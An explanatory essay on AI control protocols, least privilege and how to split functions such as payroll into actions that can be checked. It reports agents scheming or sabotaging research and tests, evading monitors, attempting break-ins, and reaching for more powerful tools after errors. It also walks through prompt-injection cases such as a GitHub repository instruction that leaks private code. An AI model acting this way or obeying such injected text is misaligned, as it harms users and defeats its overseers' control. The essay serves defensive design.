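# AI control protocols and the limits of safe delegation

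## What control protocols promise when AI may be misaligned

An AI control protocol is a fixed set of checks and restrictions meant to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Developers build these protocols mainly for AI agents, which are systems, usually based on a large language model, that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software. An agent with the right password can delete a database itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does little until somebody acts on it.

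Giving work to an agent is a form of delegation, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes from merely splitting a job into parts. Whoever delegates also passes on authority and responsibility, and so has to settle who answers for the outcome. Economists have long studied the difficulties this causes as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to someone who has different motives and may withhold information or put other interests first. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but may still have been trained on an imperfect objective and may exploit its loopholes.

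A function is a continuing job made up of many actions, such as running experiments or administering accounts, whereas a task is a single piece of work, such as fixing one bug. Some companies have gone a long way towards delegating functions to AI. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code that enters the company's codebase. In August 2026 agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that they did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathered these figures for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity inside the leading companies and that automated monitors handle most of the rest.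 People still set the broad direction and decide which models to release.

### How an agent can be misaligned

A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it would reject. This includes an agent that schemes, hiding its aims until it has a chance to act on them, and an agent that wipes a shared directory because that was the quickest way to finish the job. In practice, the second kind seems far more common. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a prototype monitor that reviewed a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from an agent misreading a request or being overeager to meet a user's goal. That is somewhat reassuring, but flags are a poor measure of how common scheming is, since a competent schemer would try to avoid being flagged.

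It is harder to say how seriously to take the scheming sort. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. No study generalised well to real deployments. However, the newest models in the sample date from mid-2025, and the assessment is already out of date. Pistillo and colleagues describe 2026 as the year of the first real incidents of limited loss of control, which involved all the leading AI companies and included attempts to hack government websites and outside firms. An attempted break-in shows that an agent used means its developers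 reject, but does not by itself show that the agent was hiding a long-term aim.

Safety tests are hard to trust, so a developer can get clean results and still not know whether its model is dangerous or misaligned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests recently failed to separate production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

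### Alignment and control

Alignment work tries to make an AI system trustworthy, while control work takes the system's motives as given and limits the damage they could lead to. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes an AI as going rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the AI's motives or its options. They can change its options by closing a route to harm or making it likely to fail, which can work even when nobody understands the AI's motives.

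Neither approach strictly requires the other. Uuk and colleagues write that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while sufficient safety measures might still control an unaligned one. Which measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any set of measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

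Google DeepMind treats alignment as the primary defence and control as an added layer. Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment team, asked in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?" The company borrows from the methods that firms use against malicious employees, although an agent may act far faster and on a larger scale than one employee could. Shah and Flynn compare the arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the pupil but stays ready to brake. This comparison slightly overstates the protection that control offers, because an instructor sees the same road as the pupil and drives better, while the supervisor of an advanced agent may have no such advantage.

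In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike supports control as insurance in case models turn out less aligned than a company believes, since monitors cost little to run and have almost no drawback. He doubts that control can justify using models that the company has not aligned well enough to trust, for example to speed up alignment research. To learn how much safety a protocol adds, a developer asks a red team to play the attacker and estimate how well the model could defeat the protocol if it tried. If the red team overlooks a strategy or fails to bring out the model's full ability, the estimate is wrong and the developer cannot tell by how much.

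Anyone who delegates based on control alone is relying on that estimate, which is shakier in some cases than in others. Leike acknowledges that some attempts to defeat a protocol are easy to score, because the model either gets past the barrier or does not, but names research sabotage as a fuzzier case where a red team may never learn whether it has tried hard enough.

### Four families of method

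Control research divides models into trusted and untrusted. A trusted model is one that its developers are confident is not working against them, though it can still make mistakes. It is usually less capable, because a weaker system has less ability to deceive. Carlsmith gives GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a standard example of a trusted model. An untrusted model is more capable, and its developers lack that confidence, although it may in fact be well behaved. The standard untrusted overseer is another copy of the system it supervises, and the two copies might collude.

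Most control methods fall into four families:

- **Trusted monitoring.** A trusted model reads the untrusted model's work and scores how suspicious it looks. A high score means that the system discards the work or alerts a person.
- **Trusted editing.** A trusted model or a person rewrites doubtful work before anyone uses it.
- **Sandboxing.** The agent works in an isolated computing environment with restricted connections to other systems, which leaves its mistakes or misdeeds few ways out.
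- **Selective expert review.** Reliable reviewers, who are few and slow, spend their time on the actions where a mistake or a betrayal would matter most.

Developers combine them. A monitor can choose what the experts see, and a sandbox can buy the experts time to look.

### What the methods need from the work

Whether control protocols succeed depends heavily on the job. First, the agent's access must have limits. A monitor can judge only the actions that pass through a channel it covers, and an environment that contains live passwords to other systems is poorly isolated. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments that gave agents legitimate, solvable tasks and varied both whether the constraints on the agent had degraded and whether an unsafe action was open to it. Substantial violations outside the task occurred only when both conditions were present, and then they occurred consistently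 across different models and fields of work. This is encouraging for delegators because they can limit an agent's access, even though it is hard to guarantee that the agent will keep to its instructions through a long job. An agent cannot take an action for which it has no access, which is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs.

Someone also has to be able to tell good work from bad. One control technique Leike lists is to use an untrusted model only where people can reliably evaluate its output. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty and cost of validating a task's result its verifiability. They place mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. Carlsmith's main worry is a still harder case, in which an advanced AI might follow a strategy that people could not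 recognise as harmful even while watching it. Monitoring by weaker models, editing and expert review would then tend to fail together, since each depends on a reviewer who can see what is wrong. The sandbox would still work, but it protects people only until they take the output out and use it.

Intervention takes time, and the work has to tolerate the delay. Shah and Flynn propose delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and real-time blocking for the most dangerous ones. Delays can be long even when a monitor works. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run ended only 2.5 hours after the review began. A delay like that would not affect a finished experiment waiting in a queue, but an agent with access to a production network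 could do a great deal in that time.

Finally, the people in charge must be able to undo the damage or live with it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. Reversibility matters because no form of review catches everything. Carlsmith points out that if experts check only a sample of actions, and a betrayal takes only a few, there may be a substantial chance that nobody looks at any of the bad ones. That chance depends on the audit budget, the amount of reliable review available in a given period. A research group can accept the risk when it could lose a week of computing, but hardly when its most capable model could be stolen.

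These needs suggest that control suits contained research much better than it suits open-world security and administrative roles, a thesis that still has to be tested. An agent can complete a contained task, such as training a small model to test a hypothesis, in an isolated environment, and people can check the output before releasing it. In an open-world task, such as responding to an intrusion or changing access permissions, the agent has to act on live systems, outside networks or people while it works.

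There are reasons to doubt that the line is so clear. Research is often contained but very hard to judge, so subtle sabotage could go unnoticed. An experiment that never touches an outside network may still do harm once people act on its result. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests meant to catch the problem, so that each generation passes its faults to a more capable one. Security and administrative jobs, meanwhile, include plenty of small actions that a person can check and reverse, such as drafting a firewall change for someone else to apply. If the thesis holds, it probably applies to kinds of action more than to job titles.

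### Deference, and the ground between

Deference means relying on an AI system's work or judgment where people could neither check it nor contain a betrayal. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* places deference at one end of a scale. At the other end, developers treat a model as maximally untrusted and design every safeguard as though the model were scheming against them. Under full deference, AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. If those AIs were seriously misaligned, their developers would be in trouble.

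Positions on the scale differ in how much protection would remain if the AI were working against its developers and in how much of the work people entrust to it, and the two can change separately. Redwood Research describes a partial form of deference in which a weak protocol guards against some of the less extreme kinds of misalignment, and people rely on the AI in a few hard-to-check subjects while doing the work themselves in others. Redwood expects control to stop being feasible once systems are capable enough. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about restricting an AI's options, but also thinks the approach is most promising for systems short of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks).

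People can also defer to an agent on some tasks while keeping it under control on others. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent's code only in a sandbox and lets nothing out until an engineer has read it. The laboratory also asks the agent which of a dozen research directions to pursue, and nobody on the staff can tell whether the advice is good. The code is under control, but the laboratory is deferring on the choice of direction, and the sandbox does nothing to prevent it from working for a year on the wrong problem. Redwood Research allows for this arrangement, in which people rely on an AI's final output while keeping security limits on the actions it takes along the way.

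Organisations can come to defer to AI agents without deciding to. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers to rubber-stamp the work or hand the review to more agents. A manager who approves every proposal for lack of time to read them has deferred to the agent, even if the written procedure still requires human approval.

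## Breaking a function into actions that can be judged

If control suits some kinds of action better than others, the decision to delegate a function to an agent starts with a list of the actions that make it up and a short description of each. Running a payroll, for example, includes adding up overtime, which anyone with a spreadsheet can check, and sending money to several hundred bank accounts, which is hard to take back. A manager who judges the payroll as a whole has to either let the agent make the payments or give up its help with the overtime.

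Few organisations seem to write such descriptions for their agents. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, observes that the terms are mostly implicit in a prompt, the permissions on a code repository and people's review habits. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a written contract with five parts: the conditions that must hold before the agent starts, the requests it handles, the outcomes that count as acceptable, a procedure for grading what it did, and the limits it must respect. The acceptable outcomes can include declining the request or passing it to a person. This is useful because an agent that stops at a doubtful request would otherwise be graded as failing, while one that carries on would be graded as succeeding.

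### What to ask about each action

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task. Six of them directly affect how much oversight an action needs, as does how quickly someone has to act.

Criticality, meaning how important a task is and how bad a failure would be, determines how much checking is worthwhile. For tasks that are unimportant, predictable and short, Tomašev and colleagues would skip the formal procedures, since specifying and verifying the work could take more effort than the work justifies. For some other work, including financial transactions, they want checks that nobody can drop for the sake of efficiency. Highly critical tasks can still be delegated. Applying the wrong tax rate to every employee would be serious, for example, but a second program could catch the mistake well before payday.

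Who or what can do that checking depends on how verifiable the work is. If a test can settle whether the work is right, software can run the test and the agent needs little trust. If success is partly a matter of judgment, the choice is between expensive human review and a more trustworthy delegate. An untrusted model is not such a delegate, so under a control protocol people must spend time checking its work.

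Reversibility affects what should happen after a failure. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are easy to undo, but would stop the work at once or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible. A single detail can determine whether an action is reversible. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The same instruction could lead the agent to move the files to the trash, where they can be restored for 30 days, or to delete them permanently. An inventory that lists only "tidying files" would hide this difference, so it makes sense to split a function wherever reversibility changes.

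Contextuality is the amount and sensitivity of the background information an agent needs. In the framework, this matters mainly for privacy, because an agent that has to know more could leak more, whereas a task that needs no background can go to a less trusted system. The need for context also makes review harder. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know about a parental leave agreement may be unable to tell whether an odd-looking pay adjustment is correct.

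Uncertainty covers ambiguous inputs, a changeable environment and doubt about whether the task will succeed. People can set checkpoints in advance when conditions are stable, but under uncertainty Tomašev and colleagues prefer to bring in a person when something unexpected happens. This is sensible if the agent is honest, but a misaligned agent may not report the unexpected event, so a separate monitor also needs to be able to bring in a person.

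Duration matters because small errors accumulate. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by having 19 models edit real documents and then reverse their own edits. In one exercise, a model split an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merged the files back together. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figure is probably lower now. Short trials also predicted long ones poorly, a finding that seems more likely to last. Two models both scored about 91% after two edits, but one finished at 48% and the other at 64%. A company that tries an agent on one month's payroll has therefore learned rather little about how it would handle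 a year of edits to the same records. Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process as well as the result during long tasks. Starting each month from the original records would also help, because old mistakes wouldn't carry over.

The time available limits which of these checks are possible. If an agent has to cut off an infected computer within seconds, nobody can approve the action first, so people have to decide beforehand what the agent may do. A payroll is easier to check before it runs, since everyone knows the deadline weeks ahead. But even with a relaxed deadline, reviewers can run out of time if there are too many actions to check, because sign-offs and audits evolved to match the pace of human work, as Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding*.

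Whether to delegate an action depends on how critical it is and whether people can check or undo it. People can give an agent an irreversible action if they can check it reliably beforehand. They can also delegate an action that is hard to check beforehand but easy to undo, if someone would notice a fault in time. People should keep critical actions that they can neither check nor undo.

### Who decides when the agent asks

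Pochampally's results suggest that it is a mistake to save work by skipping this exercise and letting the agent judge when it needs permission. He gave ten models 48 short scenarios in two forms, first asking them to judge a proposed action and then asking them to carry out the task with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The second form never mentioned permission and differed from the first in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop.

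Models did much better when a written rule determined the right choice. The three that Pochampally tested this way scored between 97.3% and 100%. The cases were short and artificial, but the results are a good reason to classify actions in advance. People also find the boundary hard to judge. Three annotators labelled the full set of 156 scenarios, choosing whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and all three agreed on only 79. It seems better for an organisation to settle such disagreements once, before the agent starts, than to leave each case to whoever is on duty.

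Still, a written rule restrains only an agent that follows it, so software also has to block the action until approval arrives.

### Splitting until someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which nobody delegates a task unless someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026) takes up the rule and concludes that people must plan in advance how to show that the work is complete, as well as how to do it.

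Splitting a vague assignment into smaller tasks can make it easier to check. Suppose a company wants an agent to resolve employees' questions about their pay. There is no test for "resolved", but the work includes finding the right payslip, recalculating the amount and drafting a reply. Software can confirm that the payslip belongs to the employee and that the recalculation agrees with an independent one, and a person can read the draft in a minute.

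Some functions can't be broken down entirely into actions that can be checked. In payroll, for example, some employees will ask for an advance on next month's salary, and deciding whether a sympathetic case deserves one takes judgment however finely the task is divided. Research runs into this difficulty far more often than payroll does. If the organisation keeps dividing the task anyway, it may end up checking something measurable, such as how fast the agent replied, instead of what it cared about. Tomašev and colleagues allow delegators to reserve particular pieces for people, which seems the right solution.

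Splitting up work can also make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents across 260 configurations, holding the tools, instructions and computing budget constant. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The agents lost information when they had to compress what they knew into messages to one another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) reports a similar problem in online search, where handing parts of a question to other agents usually lowered accuracy even though they had the same tools. The largest drop was 54 percentage points, on questions about GDP. One family of models, however, often gained from delegating.

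Both studies measured how well agents performed when they divided the work, which is separate from how finely people check it. A single agent can keep the whole plan in view while reviewers or tests examine its output at each stage. If anything, Kim and colleagues' results strengthen the case for checks along the way. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently, but 4.4-fold where a coordinator validated the pieces before combining them. So the contract-first rule is better supported as advice about where to put checks than as advice to give every piece to a different agent.

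At some point, further splitting also stops being worthwhile. Each new piece needs its own description and its own check, and *Software Delegation Contracts* notes that the value of an AI teammate depends on how much effort verification takes as well as on capability. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that too many requests for approval would encourage rubber-stamping. It is reasonable to stop when dividing an action further would no longer change anyone's decision about it.

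### A payroll, action by action

The table uses the example of a US company that pays a few hundred employees by direct deposit. It divides the company's payroll into four actions and lists a decision for each.

| Action | How someone can check it | How far someone can undo it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pay | Recalculate with separate software and compare with last month | Fully, until the money goes out | Delegate outright |
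| Preparing the payment file | Match every line to the calculated pay and the bank account on record | Fully, until the money goes out | Delegate outright |
| Changing bank details | Confirm with the employee, since the records can't settle it | Fully until the next payday, poorly afterwards | Require approval first |
| Releasing the money | Compare the totals and any unusual payments with the checked calculation | Only for some errors, within days, and without any guarantee | Keep with people |

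Calculating pay and preparing the payment file are good candidates for outright delegation because both have right answers and neither moves any money. Nobody has to approve each step, but the automatic comparisons still run every time. Salaries are sensitive, so the agent should work where it can't send the data elsewhere. A separate human approval of the payment file would probably add little, because the same person has to look at the file anyway before releasing the money.

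Changing an employee's bank details determines where every later salary goes, though it may seem like the most harmless job in the table. Microsoft describes a criminal group that, in the first half of 2025, got into the accounts of university employees in the United States and changed their payment details to redirect their future salaries to itself. No agent was responsible, but a misaligned agent with the same access could do the same damage, and so could an honest one that accepted a forged request. The change is hard to verify internally because a fraudulent account number looks just like a genuine one. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises people never to change a payment without verifying it with the intended recipient. An agent can therefore collect the request and fill in the form, while a member of staff contacts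 the employee through a channel the company already trusts. The new details take effect only after the staff member approves them.

Releasing the money is mostly irreversible. Direct deposits in the United States travel over the ACH network, which follows rules set by an organisation called Nacha. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a company has five banking days after settlement to reverse a payment and can do so only for specific errors. These include Nacha's long-standing categories of duplicate payments, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. Even then, the receiving bank doesn't have to process the reversal and may return it if the account holds too little money. In the 3,574 incidents of fraudulent domestic transfers that the FBI's center counted for 2025, victims lost about $833 million, and the center and its partner banks froze only 61% of it.

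A person who releases several hundred payments with one click isn't checking much, and the agent's arithmetic may well be better than theirs. One reason to keep a person here is accountability. Dykstra points out that a colleague who signs off can be held to account, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation arranges it. But it would be unfair to hold someone accountable without giving them real control, and Tomašev and colleagues caution against putting people into a process merely to absorb the blame. Whoever releases the payroll needs a short list of what has changed, such as new recipients, new accounts and unusually large payments, and enough time to investigate and the authority to refuse. A company might later split this action too, and let an agent release small repeat payments to accounts that haven't changed, up to a fixed total.

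Sound decisions about the separate actions don't guarantee a sound payroll. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent can be hard to detect in an isolated piece of work and may emerge only when someone combines the results. Adding a new starter, recording their hours and paying them are all routine, but if the new starter doesn't exist, together they amount to theft. Fraud examiners call this a ghost employee. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners includes it among the payroll schemes in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. Payroll fraud featured in 227 of them, with a median loss of $63,000, and typically ran for 13 months before detection. People committed these frauds, and the sample can't show how common they are. But 13 months is far longer than five banking days, so a company can't treat an absence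 of complaints as evidence that last month's payroll was right.

The remedy is to check the whole payroll run before release against information the agent didn't supply. For instance, department heads could list who works for them, and someone outside the payroll process could compare those lists with the names in the payment file. Checking the calculation again would not reveal a ghost employee, because that employee's pay may be calculated correctly.

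## Setting what the agent can reach

The second step is to give the agent only the access it needs for its delegated actions. A decision to leave payments to people doesn't stop the agent from making them if it has a login that can. In the payroll example, an agent that calculates pay has to read hours, rates and tax codes, but it doesn't need the bank's payment system. Without access to that system, it can't send money, whether because of a mistake, a misaligned aim or someone else's trick.

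The idea of limiting what a program can reach is much older than AI agents. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to 1974, when Jerome Saltzer listed the principles he saw at work in Multics, an early multi-user computer system. Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list a year later in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

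### Why companies settled for roles

Taken literally, the principle requires a new set of permissions for every job. Companies rarely manage this for their staff, since someone would have to work out what each employee needs for each assignment, grant it and revoke it afterwards. They usually grant access by role instead, so everyone in finance gets whatever finance work might require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this compromise to the time and coordination that setting permissions for each job would take.

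The result is a lot of standing access, permission that an account holds all the time, whatever task it is doing. Most of it goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows had more privilege than they needed.

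Companies can tolerate this partly because permissions are not the only restraint on employees. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) points to professional judgment, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. An accountant who could open the chief executive's salary record usually doesn't. Software can reproduce some of these safeguards, such as by requiring a second approval, but an agent has no career to lose. Shajari adds that organisations can't assume an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and hold back. The best current models may often do so, but a control protocol can't depend on it.

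### Permissions for one task at a time

Finer permissions are also much more practical for agents than for employees. An employee may be given an assignment in conversation, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out what access it needs before the agent starts. The software can then issue credentials that expire with the task and start a fresh agent for the next one, so that no account accumulates access over the years. Some of this is already possible. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that lasts an hour and works only for named repositories (the folders that hold a project's code).

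In September 2026 Noyan published a test of how well software can make these decisions. The test used 600 written requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the fewest permissions that would do the job, chosen from a set of fifteen that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests to predict the permissions from the text, and tested it on the other 100. An agent got a permission only if its department's role allowed it and the model predicted that the task needed it. Noyan gave each permission one to three risk points, 31 in total, and compared arrangements by how many points each took away.

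| Arrangement | Permissions an average task keeps, out of 15 | Risk points removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission for every task | 15 | 0% | 0 in 100 |
| Limits by role | 11.5 | 27.9% | 2 in 100 |
| Limits by role and by task | 2.4 | 84.4% | 23 in 100 |

The first row is a weak baseline, because most companies already restrict access by role to some extent. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, and there the model still removed 78% of the risk points that the role limits had left. But the measure counts every permission removed as a gain, including those the task needed, so a system that denied everything would score 100%.

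But the last column of the table shows that nearly a quarter of the tasks would have failed or sent someone a request for more access. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and at least 90% of the permissions granted, averaged across the fifteen types, had to be necessary. No setting met both conditions. In a direct comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that had seen only six examples, withheld something necessary from 11% of tasks, against 21% for the small model, but granted something unnecessary to 42%, against 23%.

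These figures come from invented requests, all of them legitimate, and the same six departments appeared in training and testing. They don't measure how well the model would handle a real company's untidy requests, or what it would do if an attacker altered the task description. Noyan expects that such an attack would lead the model to grant too much access.

Two of the findings seem likely to hold up anyway. First, the model judges the user's request instead of the agent's work, so it doesn't have to become more capable as the agent does, an advantage few jobs for a trusted model have. Second, the remaining errors came largely from permissions that were too coarse. Permission to read "the database" accounted for 34% of the risk from unnecessary grants, because it covered both harmless and confidential records. Splitting that permission in two would probably help more than using a better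 model.

Setting access is harder when an agent's needs change partway through a task. An agent repairing a faulty program may have to read the code before anyone knows what it must change. If its access is narrow, it will keep asking for more, and people tend to say yes. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but users probably approved some without checking them.

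Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting the agent borrow access instead. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for short periods, within limits its owner sets. Each loan draws on a budget that refills slowly, and powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of it. In their worked example, an agent reads some code to find a fault, borrows permission to change it for six minutes and then gives everything back, using 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for twenty minutes at the outset would have used 240. The numbers are illustrative, and whether agents would respond to such a budget is an open question.

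### When a weaker tool would do

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more power than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as healthcare, databases and government. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite its finding that 6 of the 11 agents used more power than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

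Every scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three ordinary and three with greater privileges. In one scenario, the agent had to record that an employee had a new manager. It could use the normal human-resources software, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first try, as real software sometimes does. Yang and colleagues counted a violation whenever the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

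Rates of over-privileged choices ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The errors seem to have made these choices much more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. General safety training didn't reliably help. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67% to 11%, but reduced its rate of over-privileged choices only from 69% to 63%. In a second model, that rate rose.

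In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the same scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Their results suggest that the original measure was too lenient. It does not count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though all of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 had a violation rate of 18% by the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios.

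The rerun also tested a simple remedy: labeling each tool with its level of privilege. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the move to a powerful tool. They worked better alongside an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 19%, the largest improvement of any model. Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only a fifth of the tasks but rarely overreached.

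The tools were simulated and newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a temporary fault can lead an agent to use a more powerful tool than it needs. Such faults are common in real systems. The surest remedy is to withhold the powerful tool. An agent with only the ordinary human-resources software can retry or ask for help when the software fails, but it can't rewrite the database.

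### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to. Access controls that work as designed still allow the request, because they check whether the account is authorised to make it and don't identify who induced it.

Agents built on language models are especially prone to this because their instructions and their working material both arrive as text. An email or web page can include a sentence addressed to any agent that reads it, and the agent may treat that sentence as an order. This is known as prompt injection. It can happen even if the agent is not otherwise misaligned and is trying to be helpful.

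Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa discuss a case that the security company Invariant Labs reported in 2025. An attacker could put an instruction in a public GitHub repository that steered a user's agent into reading the user's private repositories and publishing what it found. An agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. With a common type of broad access token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository its user can reach. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack, because even if the agent had obeyed the instruction, it would have had nothing private to publish.

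Limiting an agent's access helps less when the attacker wants the agent to do something its job requires it to be able to do. For example, a forged request to change an employee's bank details can succeed even if the agent has no more access than it needs.

### Harmless permissions that combine

An agent that can read private files, read web pages and send email could follow an instruction on a web page to open a private file and email its contents to a stranger. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Reviewers who consider permissions one at a time can miss the danger, because each permission can be safe on its own.

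One response is to forbid an agent from combining all three permissions. Under the borrowing scheme of Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, an agent that has held the other two cannot get the third, whatever its budget. The rule still applies after the agent gives a permission back, because what it read stays in its memory. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving code from a private project to a public one. The owner would have to approve an exception for such work.

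Noyan tested three such rules. When the task-reading model worked normally, it granted so few permissions that the rules never applied. Noyan then removed the model, leaving the agents with every permission their roles allowed. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments, but they also blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of them only because the role included both permissions in a forbidden pair, even though the task would never have used both. It would make more sense to block the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first. Noyan recommends this but has not yet tested it.

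Dividing the permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since one agent can pass along what it has read to another that can send email. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a formal way to look for such combinations. A company first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then departments, down to individual files and systems. For two actions, a and b, on different resources, Parisel defines a distance:

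d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two resources. Leaving sensitivity aside, the distance is 1/2 for resources in different divisions, 1/8 for different departments of one division and 1/32 for different parts of one department. Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", which is slightly misleading, because it measures how far apart two actions lie in the organisation, not how destructive they are. For example, the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero.

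The next step is to work out which agents can influence one another. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When U writes to something V reads, the strength of the influence is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. When they exchange messages, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. The company chooses a threshold, θ, and draws an arrow from U to V if the strength is at least θ. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent it can reach by following arrows, is allowed to do.

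A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a second limit, τ.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents form a forbidden combination. One kind arises when an agent can approve another's access and a path of arrows connects them in either direction. Another arises when a path connects agents whose reach extends into two areas that company policy keeps separate.

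In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests the release of some information and a second decides whether to grant it. The first can write a report in the finance department, and the second can read a policy in engineering, which belongs to the same division. With a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. This equals the chosen threshold, so there is an arrow from the first agent to the second. Both agents stay well within the limit τ of 0.5, and someone who read their permissions separately might find nothing wrong. But the first agent also writes the evidence that the second relies on, so it can influence the decision about its own access.

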